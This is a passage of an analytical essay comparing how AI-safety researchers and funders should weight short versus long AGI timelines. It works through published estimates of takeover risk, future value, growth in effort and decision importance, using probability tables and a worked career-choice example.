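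| Test | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes control of nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can bargain with each other | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
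| All four | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

They calculate that the future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The 90% figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. They give Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.157. Correcting this lowers Taylor's advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

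MacAskill's totals are about a quarter of Taylor's, but only the ratios between dates matter for the comparison, and those are similar. The ratios depend on small differences between guesses. The gap between 2027 and 2035 comes mostly from the last two tests, and Taylor called the numbers for both "illegible guesses". MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last one. Both said they could easily have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day.

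If the estimates are right, a person should focus on the 2027 scenario over the 2035 one only if they could reduce takeover risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario. This threshold doesn't account for how likely each scenario is. MacAskill and Taylor thought meeting it was plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, but not for funders.

Researchers and funders can have reason to plan for different timelines. Communities associated with effective altruism have grown by 10–25% a year. If total effort on AI safety grew at that rate, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large by 2035 as in 2027. Under logarithmic returns, a researcher's year of work would then reduce the risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 scenario, which easily outweighs the lower value of the future in that scenario. But a fund that grew as fast as total effort would be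 the same share of the total at both dates. It would reduce the risk equally in both scenarios, so it would do more good by planning for 2035, where the future is more valuable.

Under square-root returns and 10% growth, the researcher's advantage in 2027 falls to about 1.5, which is close to a tie. Funders also have a practical reason to prefer the later date. A slower transition would give them more time to pay for AI labour, which they could expand without recruiting anyone.

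According to MacAskill and Taylor, work on improving the future has more leverage on long timelines because humanity is then more likely to avoid an AI takeover and benefit from the improvement. They were unsure whether people could improve the future by more or by less on long timelines. A later generation would understand the problems better, but today's safety researchers have unusually close links to the leading AI companies and would probably lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took over from those companies.

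### Choosing a percentile

Delaney listed arguments on both sides and found those for short timelines slightly stronger. He suggested planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived. The 30th percentile falls in early 2029 in Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research and in about 2033 in Ord's forecast for transformative AI.

A percentile is easy to communicate, but planning for one can leave out the scenario that matters most. In the running example, the 30th percentile is year 30, because the chance of a deadline in year 10 is only 20%. Someone who planned for year 30 would ignore the early scenario, which accounts for 71% of the value of an extra researcher-year under logarithmic returns. Delaney acknowledged that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all possible dates.

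His list includes an argument he calls "firefighting". If the overall risk from AI is low, most of the disasters that do happen may follow an unusually early arrival, so people who want to prevent disasters should prepare for that. The argument makes the same kind of mistake as planning only for futures that end well, because a scenario can account for many failures even if extra work wouldn't help in it. In the running example, the early scenario accounts for 33% of failures whether difficulty is log-uniform or lognormal with σ = 1, but its share of the value of extra work is 71% in the first case and 15% in the second.

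Several of Delaney's other arguments depend on who is planning. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence if AI takes longer. Advocates who expect the current US administration to reject safety regulation may do better under a later one. He therefore recommended that staff at AI companies and in key government roles focus on very short timelines and that high-school students focus on longer ones, even if they all accept the same forecast.

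### Weighting dates by importance and leverage

In *Timelines to what?*, a Coefficient Giving post, Levin questions the idea of a single deadline. People will make important decisions about AI both before and after it reaches any given level of ability, and have probably made some already. Levin therefore replaces the arrival date with a distribution of *decision importance*, the share of important decisions that falls in each period, and multiplies it by leverage.

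The importance figures come from a conversation with Greenblatt, and they run later than his forecast for AI itself. Levin multiplied them by the leverage of work in each period:

| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

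Levin applied this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make the person 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. The person would achieve nothing while studying.

If AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the degree and the job would be equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Under the distribution of importance, a student who takes the degree gives up the 15% before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% between 2029 and 2036, which is 18%, so the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment for leverage, the student gives up 44% and gains only 17%, so taking a job at once is much better. The degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to make up the difference.

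Weaker multipliers give the same verdict:

| Multipliers for the four periods | Adjusted shares | Given up by studying | Gained from the degree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15%, 25%, 20%, 40% | 15% | 18% | Degree |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24%, 27%, 21%, 28% | 24% | 19% | Job |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32%, 26%, 21%, 21% | 32% | 19% | Job |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44%, 24%, 19%, 13% | 44% | 17% | Job |

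The job becomes the better choice once work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work between 2029 and 2036. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the result, because the degree has no effect by then. The importance figures matter just as much as the multipliers. If the share of importance before 2029 were 17.5% instead of 15%, with the other shares reduced in proportion, the two options would tie without any adjustment for leverage. Levin wrote before METR's November report, and anyone who has since moved a few percentage points of importance into the next two years should now prefer the job, with or without the leverage adjustment.

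The 15% covers all decisions before 2029, including any made before the course begins, so it may overstate what the student gives up by taking the degree. If a third of that importance lies in decisions made before January 2027, the student gives up only 10%, and the multiplier has to exceed 1.8 to reverse the verdict.

Levin's calculation also assumes that each year's work affects only decisions made in the same period, though a policy or research result may remain useful for later ones. If all work kept its full value, the degree would still be the better choice without the multipliers and the worse choice with them, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption.

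Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey of its own staff, and said they might be completely wrong. A multiplier of three is still plausible. The midpoint of 2029–2036 is five years after the midpoint of the two years of study. Work would be worth three times as much in the earlier period if total effort grew by about 25% a year under logarithmic returns, or by 55% a year under square-root returns. Growth of 10% a year would give multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.3 respectively, either of which is enough to favour the job in Levin's original example.

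Levin didn't conclude that the field should abandon long-term work. Its current mix of projects might already be close to what the weighted distribution implies. If so, Levin and Ord would disagree more about which mistake people are likely to make than about what people should do.

### What each disagreement turns on

Ord and the AI Futures Project disagree about how likely early arrival is. Ord's forecast gives about a 10% chance of arrival by early 2029 and a 40% chance between then and 2038, so the early period is a quarter as likely as the later one. The calculation based on MacAskill and Taylor's figures found that, under logarithmic returns, a researcher has between 1.4 and 4.6 times as much leverage in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, after allowing for the value of the future. Multiplying by a quarter gives 0.35 to 1.15, which mostly favours the later scenario. Lifland and colleagues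 consider 2027 more likely than not, so with the same leverage their forecast favours the early scenario throughout the range. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts use different milestones and Ord's predates METR's report.

There is more evidence about probability than about any of the other quantities. METR had access to a company's internal data, and Naam used records of real work. But they disagree about how well benchmark performance predicts performance on messy research, and forecasters have to judge whether the recent speed-up will continue.

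The argument between Levin and Ord depends most on total effort. Nobody in this debate has counted how much work currently goes towards each scenario, although Delaney suggested doing so. A count would show whether people in the field neglect slow projects. Future effort is harder to estimate because it depends on whether governments start to take the risk seriously.

Levin and Delaney argue that people can target their work better if AI arrives soon, since they know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved. MacAskill and Taylor reply that extra years would improve people's understanding of the problem. Both claims can be true, because the first is about work done today and the second about work done later. Neither side has measured how much AI safety research from ten years ago is still useful, which would be the most direct evidence on Levin and Delaney's claim.

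There is a historical record of growth, but its range of 10–25% a year is wide enough to change the answer, and it covers a broader community than AI safety. It also doesn't measure how quickly one person's influence would grow. A student choosing between a degree and a job should care more about how previous graduates fared than about how fast the field is growing.

Estimates of the value of success rest almost entirely on judgment, but in MacAskill and Taylor's estimates that value changes the comparison between 2027 and 2035 by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. Growth in total effort changes the comparison by a factor of 2.1 to 6 under logarithmic returns. A researcher choosing between those two dates would therefore learn more from a better estimate of future effort than from a more careful estimate of how good the future will be.
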